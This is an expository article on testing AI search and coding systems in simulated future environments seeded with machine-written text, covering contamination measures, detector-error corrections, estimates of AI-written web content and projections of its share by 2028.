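# Testing AI models in simulated future environments filled with machine-generated content

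## What does it mean to test a model in a simulated future?

Testing an AI model in a simulated future means giving it an ordinary task, such as answering questions from web pages or repairing software, in an environment that researchers have altered to resemble one it may encounter months or years later. AI systems now write a large part of online text and code, which later systems then use. Researchers therefore add increasing amounts of AI-written documents or code to a test environment and measure how the results change. The altered corpus, search index or codebase is called a *projected environment*, and adding the machine-written material is called *seeding*. Most of these experiments began as contamination studies, which examined how machine-written text affects search systems but did not forecast when a given amount of it would appear.

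### One query, from search to answer

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the task is to answer questions from documents, the benchmark also needs a corpus, which is the collection of documents the system can use. A search index is a lookup structure that lets software search the corpus without reading every document for each query. The retriever picks documents from the index. BM25, a long-established retriever, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the query and each document into a list of numbers, then pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

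In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) trace how a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answers the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live-video site). A search finds six pages, including a Wikipedia list of the most-followed channels and articles from TechRadar and Dexerto. Software strips menus and other clutter from the pages, numbers the remaining texts and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from these texts and cite the ones that informed the answer. The model then writes its reply. This procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Given the same six pages ten times, GPT-5.2 produced ten different answers. One streamer, Kai Cenat, appeared in all ten and another, Squeezie, in two. Because answers vary even when the documents stay the same, a test has to measure this variation before changing the documents.

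Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, one of the earlier experiments with seeding, write the procedure as a formula:

f(q, D, K) = G(p, q, R(q, D), K)

The retriever R takes a query q and returns a few documents from the collection D. The generation step G then combines those documents with the query, a prompt p and the knowledge K stored in the model to produce an answer. A projected environment changes only the document collection D.

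### Why the documents change

D changes for many reasons, including people's use of the models. For example, someone might ask a model a question, expand the reply into an article and publish it, and the next search may return that article. Druck and Smith ran an AI-text detector over the pages that ChatGPT cited for their test questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Because detectors make mistakes and the count includes pages of mixed authorship, we can be more confident in the rise than in the exact percentages.

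Machine learning theorists call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as a risky borrower. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts alter traffic in a similar way. If θ is the model in use, D(θ) is the data that result from using it, and a model that did well on the old data may do badly on D(θ). Usually nobody knows D(θ) in advance, and a projected environment can be seen as a hand-built guess at it. The fit is loose because the basic theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out, the environment in this basic theory has no memory of earlier models. Articles from last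 year's models stay online, so the "stateful" variants of the theory come closer to describing the web.

### Four ways to test

A fixed benchmark uses the same questions, documents and scoring every time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed benchmark for research agents, which are models that run many searches before they answer. It has 830 hard questions and 100,195 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 as its retriever and 70.1% with a dense retriever. The model, questions and documents were the same in both runs, so the gain came from the retriever. Fixed benchmarks are good for isolating causes in this way, but they can't reflect changes to the web after their documents were collected.

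A refreshed benchmark regularly replaces its questions or documents with recent ones but keeps the same type of task and scoring method. It shows how well a model handles current material, so it may be a good guide to *drift*, the change over time in a deployed model's inputs and in its behavior as a result. But a lower score on a new edition can have several causes, such as harder questions or worse documents, and the score alone does not show which is responsible.

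Testing on the live web holds only the questions and the model constant. It is the most realistic kind of test but among the hardest to repeat, because the pages and the search engine's ranking change between runs in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the same trade-off, in which live search reflects realistic browsing conditions but its changing backend limits controlled and reproducible evaluation. A live test can compare complete systems at a given moment, but it is poorly suited to finding out which part of a system is responsible for its performance.

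In a projected environment, the questions, model, retriever and prompt stay fixed while the documents change by a known amount, so any difference in results larger than the ordinary variation between runs comes from the documents. The designer can also know which statements in the corpus are true and which document each statement comes from. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason for constructing a corpus, since complete factual ground truth is generally unavailable for documents found in the wild. The drawback is that every result describes only what happens if the documents change in this particular way, and a careful experiment doesn't make that change more likely. Druck and Smith, for instance, leave out all the other content people would publish in the meantime, because simulating it would have introduced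 too many free parameters.

### Reading machine text and training on it

Machine-written text can also reach a model through its training data, which changes K instead of D in the formula above. The best-known result is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. The models lose the rare cases first and may end up with a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a standard text dataset, had it generate an artificial dataset of equal size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random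 10% of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor.

Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which collapse occurs. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, distinguish *replace*, where each generation trains only on the newest output, from *accumulate*, where old data stay in the training set. They analyse the accumulating case for a simple statistical model, a multivariate bell curve, refitted repeatedly to a growing mixture of real and generated samples without telling the two apart. Let α be the generated fraction of a new batch and w the batch's weight in all the data so far. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when the sum of (1 − α)w over all rounds is infinite, so fresh real data must keep arriving and must not dwindle too quickly. Any fixed real fraction above zero is enough. Convergence slows once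 generated samples make up more than half of each batch, so the result is less reassuring for a finite number of rounds.

Projected environments measure test-time effects, which require no training. A model with frozen weights can answer differently when its retriever returns different pages. Druck and Smith suggest that the consequences could be even more dramatic than in training, because an answer draws on only a handful of documents, while a training set draws on much of the internet. They do not retrain the model between rounds, nor do Chen and colleagues in the main simulation of *Spiral of Silence*. These experiments therefore isolate test-time effects, whereas a real system would eventually face training effects at the same time.

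### The general recipe

The experiments differ a good deal in detail, but they share a set of ingredients:

1. A human baseline: documents that people wrote, on which the researchers first record the system's scores.
2. A generator: a model and a prompt that together produce the new documents.
3. A share: how much of the collection is to be machine-written, usually in rising steps.
4. A rule for whether each new document joins the collection or takes the place of an old one.
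5. A fixed task, with the same questions, retriever, prompt and scoring throughout.
6. Control runs, which repeat the test without the ingredient under study.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran one such test in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with reference answers, and fetched ten Google results for each. In each of twenty rounds, they added one AI-written document per question. They generated these documents with GPT-5-nano, a small model, because a content farm would also want something fast and cheap. The pool for each question grew from ten documents to thirty, and the machine-written share rose from zero to two thirds. Other designs repeatedly feed the system's own answers back into the index and ask the questions again.

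Yu and colleagues treat their Google results as the uncontaminated baseline but describe no check of who wrote them. If the detector figures from Druck and Smith are roughly right, a recent set of search results already contains a good deal of machine text, and "0%" means only that the researchers have not added any yet. Older question-answering corpora avoid this problem but look less like today's web.

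### Pool share, exposure share and citation share

The share of machine-written text can be measured among the pages available, the pages retrieved, and the pages cited. Suppose ten pages are available for a query and a model wrote four of them. The *pool share* is 40%. If the retriever returns five pages, three of them machine-written, the *exposure share* is 60%. If the answer cites four of those five, including all three machine-written pages, the *citation share* is 75%. The retriever caused the rise from 40% to 60%, and the language model's choice of what to cite caused the rise from 60% to 75%.

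A single query is weak evidence, because a retriever that picked five of these ten pages at random would return three or more of the machine-written ones about a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 questions, luck mostly averages out. Yu and colleagues found that with BM25, a pool share of 50% corresponded to an exposure share of 68% and a citation share of 77%. They call these three quantities contamination rates.

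Such a gap may arise because the retriever found better pages. GPT-5-nano compiled each machine document from several of the human pages, and a judge model rated 67% of the compiled documents correct, against 52% of the originals. The gap therefore can't be attributed to *source bias*, a retriever's tendency to rank machine text above human text of the same meaning (or the reverse), because the documents differed in meaning. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) avoids this problem by having a model rewrite every human document without changing its meaning. The paper acknowledges that such rewrites may not capture the full variety of AI text found outside experiments.

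### Control runs and the size of the pool

The simplest control is to run everything without seeding. Druck and Smith did this and saw only the variation they expected from sampling a model's answers repeatedly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), which corrupts passages after retrieval, uses four controls: clean passages, a corruption dose of zero, irrelevant passages, and a "closed-book" run in which the model answers without any documents. The closed-book run shows how many questions the model can answer from memory. If it can answer most of them, its accuracy will stay steady whatever happens to the documents, so that accuracy doesn't measure the quality of retrieval.

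None of these controls accounts for the fact that adding documents makes the pool larger as well as more artificial. Size alone can change the scores substantially. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) enlarged a fictional company's document collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents while keeping the questions and the relevant evidence fixed. The score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 and from 58.1 to 29.9 with dense retrieval. Yet in *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that a larger corpus consistently improved RAG on several open-domain question sets, mainly because more passages contained the answer.

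Whether adding documents helps or hurts retrieval can even depend on the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* added ordinary web pages to its corpus, which grew nearly a hundredfold, to 9,771,311 documents. BM25 then placed 8.0% of the evidence documents in its top hundred results, up from 4.7%, while the best dense retriever dropped from 47.7% to 37.6%. Chen and colleagues think the larger collection gave BM25 a better estimate of which words are rare. The dense retriever scores each page independently of the others, so adding pages could lower an evidence document's rank but not raise it.

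A seeding experiment that adds machine-written documents needs a parallel run that adds the same number of human documents, on the same topics and of similar length. Yu and colleagues describe no such run. Their retriever returns ten documents, which is the entire pool at the start, but by the last round it picks ten from thirty. If answers hold steady or improve, the reason could be the machine text or the wider choice. The eleventh to thirtieth Google results for each question would have made a rough control, though lower-ranked pages tend to be less relevant, which would favour the machine text in the comparison. Replacing documents instead of adding them keeps the pool at a constant size, but it may remove the only human page that held the answer. Replacing each page with a machine-written version of itself avoids both problems, provided that rewritten human pages are an acceptable stand-in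 for what machines will publish.

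## How much of the future environment should be machine-written?

The designer of a projected environment has to decide how many machine-written documents to include, whether they are added to a collection or replace human-written ones. The obvious starting point is their share of today's web. Estimates from 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, largely because researchers counted different pages, so it helps to check which pages an estimate covers before using it in an experiment.

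### Stock and flow

The *stock* is everything online at a given date, and the *flow* is what people publish in a given period. The stock still includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its machine-written share is lower than the flow's.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate of the existing stock of machine-written text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters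 of main text, which excludes most individual posts and comments, and the archive lacks sites that require a login or block crawlers.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* An AI-text detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%. The second figure is closer to the AI-written share of newly published pages, although it pools more than three years of publishing. It also rests on a small and unusual part of the sample, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and blogs and news sites probably date their pages more often than shops or restaurants do.

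Two other groups measured new material directly. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of the new English-language pages that the Internet Archive saved by mid-2025. They took one page per website, so a content farm with a million pages counts the same as a personal homepage. The marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and listicles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English pages dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed around half since early 2025.

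Graphite's figure is the highest of these, even though it counts an article only if most of the text looks AI-written or AI-assisted. This is probably because articles and listicles are what people most often mass-produce with AI. A looser definition gives a much higher share. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine text, cites a 2025 analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs in which 74% of new webpages "include" AI content. A page with one AI-written paragraph could count toward that 74% but not toward Graphite's figure.

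The choice between flow and stock depends on the questions in the test. For a question about last week's election, nearly every relevant page is new, so the machine-written share of new pages (the flow) is the better guide, and half is a reasonable figure for English articles. For a question about Roman aqueducts, many useful pages are twenty years old, so the share of all existing pages (the stock) is more accurate. A test with both kinds of question probably shouldn't use one share for all of them.

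### Correcting for detector errors

Nobody recorded who wrote most webpages, so all of these shares come from detectors, and detectors make two kinds of mistake. A detector's sensitivity, S, is the probability that it flags a machine-written page. Its false-positive rate, F, is the probability that it flags a human one. If the true machine-written share is p, then

share flagged = p × S + (1 − p) × F

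and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − F) / (S − F)

To measure F, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, so practically every flag had to be an error. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages from those years and 28.5% of the bilingual pages. An uncorrected count would therefore have shown a large share of machine-written pages on the bilingual web even in 2019. To measure S, they used text known to be machine-written. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully generated English text but only 36.3% of machine text in other languages.

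If the detector flags 20% of a set of English pages, the formula gives a true share of (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 23%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They don't cancel in other languages, where, with a sensitivity of 36.3% and no false positives, a flagged share of 6% would imply a true share of about 17%.

The full statistical model is more elaborate than this formula. It lets error rates differ by language, type of site and length of page, and it lets them shift once after 2021, because newer language models may be harder or easier to detect. The assumption about shifts matters because no recent snapshot is known to be free of AI text, so a rise in flags could come from more AI pages or more false positives. Across the versions of the model that allow one shift and let prevalence change over time, the August 2026 estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no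 shift it is 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate vary from one snapshot to the next, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much variation the researchers allowed. The published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once, so it understates the uncertainty.

Detector error explains little of the gap between this estimate and Pew's. Both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, yet Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%. In Pew's data, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that as the false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula raises Pew's estimate only from 10% to 12.6%.

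Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues include only captures with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of Common Crawl's captures. If the others were counted as human-written, a share of 32.8% would drop to 19%. They estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English captures without the filter. Pew Research Center's 10% is below this range, although they say the range "brackets" it. Different cut-off scores may explain what is left. Pew chose its cut-off to match a commercial detector, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text. The filtered figure is more useful for a projected environment because pages with hardly any text seldom answer a question.

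### Where the machine-written pages are

An average for the whole web hides large differences between its parts. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The most central group has a few hundred domains, including WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least central group has 90% of all domains, including a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

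| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Long pages (300 words or more) | 30.2% |
| Short pages (under 150 words) | 15.2% |

The gap between central and peripheral sites hardly changes when the researchers adjust for language, page length and type of domain. The two least central of their six groups account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. The figure for pages without English is the least reliable in the table, because only one detector scored those pages and its estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the version of the model.

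Over the whole period, the most central group of sites had 4.2% of the pages with enough text but 30.2% of the PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. That person would see less AI text than the average of 24% implies, which is a reason to use a lower share in a test that imitates ordinary browsing. Whether this also applies to AI search depends on which pages the search system picks.

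### What AI search engines cite

AI search relies heavily on machine-written pages for some questions. Druck and Smith of Graphite found that such pages made up 42.7% of ChatGPT's citations in June 2026. The share was 45.8% for questions that compare things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and 27.5% for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. More than four fifths of the questions were comparisons, so the overall figure mostly reflects those. Marketers try hard to appear in answers to comparison questions, which gives them good reason to publish many pages on those topics.

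In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on other subjects, namely politics, health and the environment, to four AI search tools and collected 26,266 different cited pages. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, a commercial version of Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot (Microsoft's chatbot), 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

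These figures are probably underestimates. In a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, the detector missed 31.4%. If it misses the same proportion of cited pages and never flags a human-written one, the overall share is about 23%. ChatGPT's 7.3% is also low because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. Excluding those pages would raise it to about 10%, assuming the average extraction rate applies to ChatGPT.

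Even so, 10% and 42.7% are far apart for the same product, partly because the studies defined AI-generated pages differently. Druck and Smith used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted pages it labelled as mixed, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that their detector called only "possibly" AI. Subject matter probably explains more of the gap. Health and politics are covered by government sites, journals and encyclopedias, while recommendations for video doorbells come mainly from listicles. In the audit, the 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, which fits the pattern of central and peripheral sites.

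These figures are shares of citations, not of the documents in the pool, so a designer shouldn't simply use one as the machine-written share of a test collection. They do show that using the same share for every topic would be wrong even for today's environment.

### How much code do agents write?

For code, the share of projects in which an AI agent has done anything is easy to confuse with the share of the code that agents wrote.

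Good estimates exist for the share of projects where a coding agent has left any trace. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put it at 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in October 2025. A survey by Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), put it at 22.2 to 28.7% by February 2026. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports that the same survey covered 128,018 projects and found agent activity in codebases of all sizes and ages. Agents' involvement in these projects ranges from a handful of changes to the majority.

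*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) gives the best public figure for the share of coding work done by AI agents. Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for commits (saved sets of changes) with the mark of an AI agent, and found them in 315,426 projects between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, AI-attributed commits grew from 1.6% of all activity in December to 6.7% in March, excluding activity by older kinds of bot. Roughly a quarter of projects show some agent activity, and agents make perhaps one in fifteen commits in the projects that use them.

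The 6.7% is a lower bound, and the true share may be much higher, because many agents leave no mark in the commit record. One dataset covering December 2024 to July 2025 contains 814,522 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) opened by OpenAI's Codex, but an archive snapshot from October 2025 contains only 843 commits attributed to Codex. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit under a person's name, which removes the agent's name. Searching only for the official account of Anthropic's Claude Code would have found 3.3% of the commits that a combination of methods found.

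Commits are also a poor measure of how much code agents write. In a small sample, commits by the OpenHands agent added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If that ratio held for all agents, and for averages as well as medians, agents making 6.7% of commits would add about 12% of the new lines.

The steep rise in three months is hard to extrapolate because the researchers selected only projects that had an AI commit at some point in the period. A project that first used an agent in March counts as zero in December's average, so growth within this group overstates growth across all projects.

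Large companies report much higher shares of machine-written code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites news reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, according to Google in 2026, and as much as 30% of Microsoft's, according to its chief executive in 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and it is unclear whether code counts as generated when a programmer accepts a suggestion and then edits it. Still, the figures suggest that open-source commits credited to an agent account for only part of all machine-written code.

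All these percentages describe projects or new work, not the machine-written share of all existing code, which must be far lower in old projects. Khosravani and Mockus looked at 100 projects with configuration files for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and found two clusters. Some projects had adopted it within a week of starting, and others years or even decades into their history. Microsoft's .NET runtime adopted it after about 24 years. An agent working in the .NET runtime in 2028 will still read mostly human-written code, while an agent working in a project started in 2026 may read hardly any. Few real projects would match a test that gave every codebase the same average machine-written share, so it makes more sense to test old and new codebases separately.

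### A two-year projection

A designer has at least three simple ways to project what share of webpages will contain AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2028, two years after the 24% estimate.

If the machine-written share keeps growing at its recent rate of 8.1 percentage points a year, it will rise from 23.6% to 39.8% in two years. This linear projection needs no assumption about why the share grows, but the trend can't hold indefinitely, because the share would pass 100% in early 2036.

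New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, with growth that is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of the share s, ln(s / (1 − s)), rise by the same amount every year. The share was 23.6% in August 2026, and subtracting 8.1 points a year gives 10.9% for January 2025. The log-odds therefore rose from −2.10 to −1.17 over that period, or 0.59 a year. At that rate they would reach about 0.01 in August 2028, which is a share of 50%.

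That result depends on the assumptions behind the curve. A curve that passes through the August 2026 estimate with a slope of 8.1 points a year at that date, rather than through the estimates for both dates, gives 43%. A curve that passes through both estimates but has a ceiling of 50% gives 40%, the same as the straight line.

The third method keeps track of stock and flow. Let s be the machine-written share of the stock, f the machine-written share of new pages, and r the turnover, meaning the fraction of next year's stock that is new. The rest of next year's stock, 1 − r, consists of old pages and keeps the old share. So next year's share is (1 − r)s + rf, or

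s′ = s + r(f − s)

If s = 0.24, f = 0.5 (from Graphite's count of new articles) and r = 0.3 (an illustrative value), the share is 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.318 after one year and 0.318 + 0.3 × 0.182 = 0.373, or about 37%, after two. The machine-written share of the stock never passes 50%, because it can only approach the share among new pages.

The value of r is a guess, but past growth provides a rough check. If f is fixed at 0.5, the rise from 10.9% to 23.6% between January 2025 and August 2026 implies a turnover, r, of about 0.22 a year. Using that value lowers the projection for August 2028 to 34%.

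| Method | August 2028 | August 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 8.1 points a year | 40% | 64% |
| Logistic curve through both dates, ceiling 100% | 50% | 86% |
| Logistic curve through both dates, ceiling 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Stock and flow, f = 0.5, r = 0.3 | 37% | 46% |
| Stock and flow, f = 0.5, r = 0.22 | 34% | 42% |

The projection methods differ by 16 points at two years and by 44 at five. An environment meant to represent 2028 therefore has some support in the data, but one meant to represent 2031 depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

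The stock-flow rule seems the most sensible of the three because it describes how pages accumulate, but its assumptions are shaky too. It treats the pages that disappear as a random selection of old ones, and it leaves out people's use of AI to rewrite existing pages. It also fits the recent past poorly. With constant r and f, the yearly gain should shrink as s approaches f, yet Visokay and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled. Perhaps people are publishing more because AI has made it easier, which would raise r. Or the share may still be rising among new pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product pages and pages in other languages. If either trend continues, 37% is too low.

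The estimate may also be too high. Graphite measured English articles, where AI writing is especially common, and 37% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contain no English. If AI writes 40% of new pages overall, the two-year projection with r = 0.3 drops to 32%. The definitions also differ, since a page with light AI editing can count toward the 24% but not toward Graphite's half.

Most existing tests use English documents, so it may be best to project the English figures. The machine-written share of English-only pages was 32.8% in August 2026 and had been growing by 10.8 points a year. Over two years, linear extrapolation gives a share of 54%, while the stock-flow rule, with f = 0.5 and r = 0.3, gives 42%.

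### The forecast of 90% by 2026

A 2020 forecast that up to 90% of online content could be synthetic by 2026 was far too high for text on webpages. The synthetic share of all such text reached about 24%, and even among new English articles it settled at around half.

The forecast is difficult to score exactly, because "up to 90%" allows for any lower number and "content" includes images, video and social media posts, which the measurements above leave out. Under a definition as loose as Ahrefs's, new pages come fairly close to the forecast, but the whole stock of pages was never likely to. Even if AI had written every new page since ChatGPT's release, with a turnover of 0.3 a year, old human pages would still have made up 0.7 to the power of 3.7, or 27%, of the stock by August 2026, leaving 73% machine-written. A forecast of the stock therefore has to account for existing pages, even if it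 assumes that AI will soon write nearly everything new.

*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, repeats a similar forecast with a later date, that between 90% and 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by 2030. If "AI-assisted" includes spell-checking, the prediction may well come true without telling us much. On the stricter definition, even the fastest curve in the table above reaches only about 80% by the end of 2030.

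### One share, a few scenarios or a full sweep

There is a decent case for testing at a single best-guess share of machine-written content. A company that plans to run a search agent in 2028 wants to know how well it will work then, and laboratories can easily compare a single result. Testing at one share also leaves more of the budget for questions and repeat runs. Druck and Smith often paid $5 or more per question for one simulation and could not afford to test every combination of dataset, model and design.

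No estimate of the future share of machine-written text is reliable enough to justify testing at that share alone. The two-year projections range from 32% to 50%, and today's shares vary even more by source, from 5.8% on .gov pages to 45.8% of ChatGPT's citations for comparison questions. A single test also can't show how fast results change with the share. If a model is 65% accurate in an environment with 37% machine text and the real share turns out to be 50%, testers have no way to adjust the result.

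Using a few scenarios avoids some of these problems. A designer might set the machine-written share at 24% for no change, 37% for the stock-flow projection and 50% for the logistic curve. The designer can also change other things to match each scenario, such as the kind of machine-written text and the topics where it is most common, which is harder to do in twenty small steps. But readers tend to treat the middle scenario as a forecast however it is labelled, and three scenarios give only a rough idea of where a threshold lies. If accuracy is the same at 24% and 37% and ten percentage points lower at 50%, the drop may be gradual or may all happen at 45%.

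Sweeping the machine-written share from 0 to 100% requires no forecast. It shows where performance starts to fall and whether it falls gradually or suddenly, and it stays useful when estimates of the share change. Anyone who had relied on the 2020 forecast and built a single environment at 90% to represent 2026 would have tested models on a web that didn't come to exist, while a sweep would have included 24%.

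The main objection to a sweep is that much of the testing covers machine-written shares that may never occur. At 100% the model has no human-written pages to find, so the result is more of a stress test than a projection. A sweep can also produce false thresholds. With 1,000 questions and accuracy around 70%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, and one or two of twenty steps are likely to look like a sudden drop. Asking the same questions at every step helps, as does repeating the sweep with newly generated documents. Even a real threshold may be specific to the set-up. If the retriever returns five documents and the model goes with the majority, behaviour will change when three of the five are machine-written, and a retriever that returns twenty could move that point.

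On balance, a sweep with the forecasts marked as a band seems the best default. A few scenarios are a fair substitute where each run is expensive. It makes sense to put more steps at the low end, because Druck and Smith found that a single article based on the model's own answer had almost as much effect after one round as replacing every source. Pool size limits how small those steps can be, since with ten documents per question the smallest share above zero is 10%. Yu and colleagues added one document per round, so the machine-written share rose from zero to 9% in the first step but only from 65.5% to 66.7% in the last, which made their sweep coarsest in the range that today's web is passing through.

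The starting point needs care as well, since a baseline taken from the current web already contains some machine text. Let b be that hidden share and a the fraction of the final pool that the designer has added. The true share is then

b + a(1 − b)

With b = 0.24, a pool in which half the documents are added machine text is actually 62% machine-written, because 24% of the other half is machine-written too. To reach a true 50%, the added documents should make up only 34% of the pool. A designer who ignores this may report that a system copes well with 50% machine text when it has coped with 62%, or place a threshold about twelve points too low.

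How the machine-written pages are spread across questions also matters. An average of 40% can mean that every question has a pool with 40% machine text, or that 40% of questions have only machine text and the rest have none. If, hypothetically, accuracy were 70% for questions with less than half machine text and 50% for those with more, overall accuracy would be 70% with the even spread and 62% with the uneven one. The measurements by topic suggest that the real web is somewhere between these extremes, with comparison questions well above the average and government information well below it.

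A sweep across machine-written shares can account for differences between question types after the fact, if the designer reports results separately for each type. An evaluator can then take the score for comparison questions at, say, 60% and for health questions at 25%, and weight them by how often users ask each kind. Averaging can also account for uncertainty about the future. If the projections of 34%, 40% and 50% seem equally plausible, the expected score is the average of the scores at those three shares.

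## What kind of machine-written text should be added?

After deciding how much machine-written text to add to a test collection, a designer has to choose what kinds of documents to use, which models should write them, and how to prompt those models. Two collections that are both 37% machine-written can differ greatly if one contains careful paraphrases of encyclopedia entries and the other contains hastily generated product reviews.

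### The options

| Kind of text | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of human pages | Comparing human and machine wording while the meaning stays the same | They add no new content |
| Articles written from scratch | Imitating pages that people generate from a title or keyword | Facts, length and quality change along with the wording |
| Content-farm summaries of several pages | Imitating pages built to rank well in search | They may answer the question better than any single human page |
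| Human drafts edited by AI | Imitating assisted writing | Nobody knows how much editing is typical |
| Deliberately false text | Stress tests | It is a poor guide to ordinary pages |

The designer also has to choose which model or models will generate the text. Using one model keeps the experiment simple, but the result may reflect that model's quirks. Using several is closer to the real web, where people use whichever chatbot they have. Cheap models make sense for imitating content farms, as Yu and colleagues argued, while a company may well write its help pages with the best model it can get. A test that uses only the best model could contain too few factual errors, or too many if it uses only the cheapest.

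### What AI-written webpages are like

The best evidence on real machine-written pages comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The study ran an AI-text detector, Pangram v3, on 33 monthly samples of English webpages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. For each month, it estimated how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted and measured six other properties of the pages. It then tested whether each property rose or fell with the amount of AI text.

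| Property | Measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | Average similarity between pairs of pages, based on a neural network's numerical representations | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Positive tone | Share of pages that a sentiment classifier labels positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False statements | Share of claims that human fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
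| Outbound links | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetitiveness | How far a compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Similarity in style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant. In a direct comparison of the two groups, AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were (0.0701 against 0.0526), and their average score for positive sentiment was 107% higher (0.704 against 0.340).

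The monthly correlations would be weak evidence by themselves, because anything else that changed steadily on the web in those years would also correlate with AI text. The direct comparisons are more convincing, though they may partly reflect subject matter. If people use AI mostly for marketing pages, AI text will seem more cheerful and uniform partly because marketing pages are like that whoever writes them.

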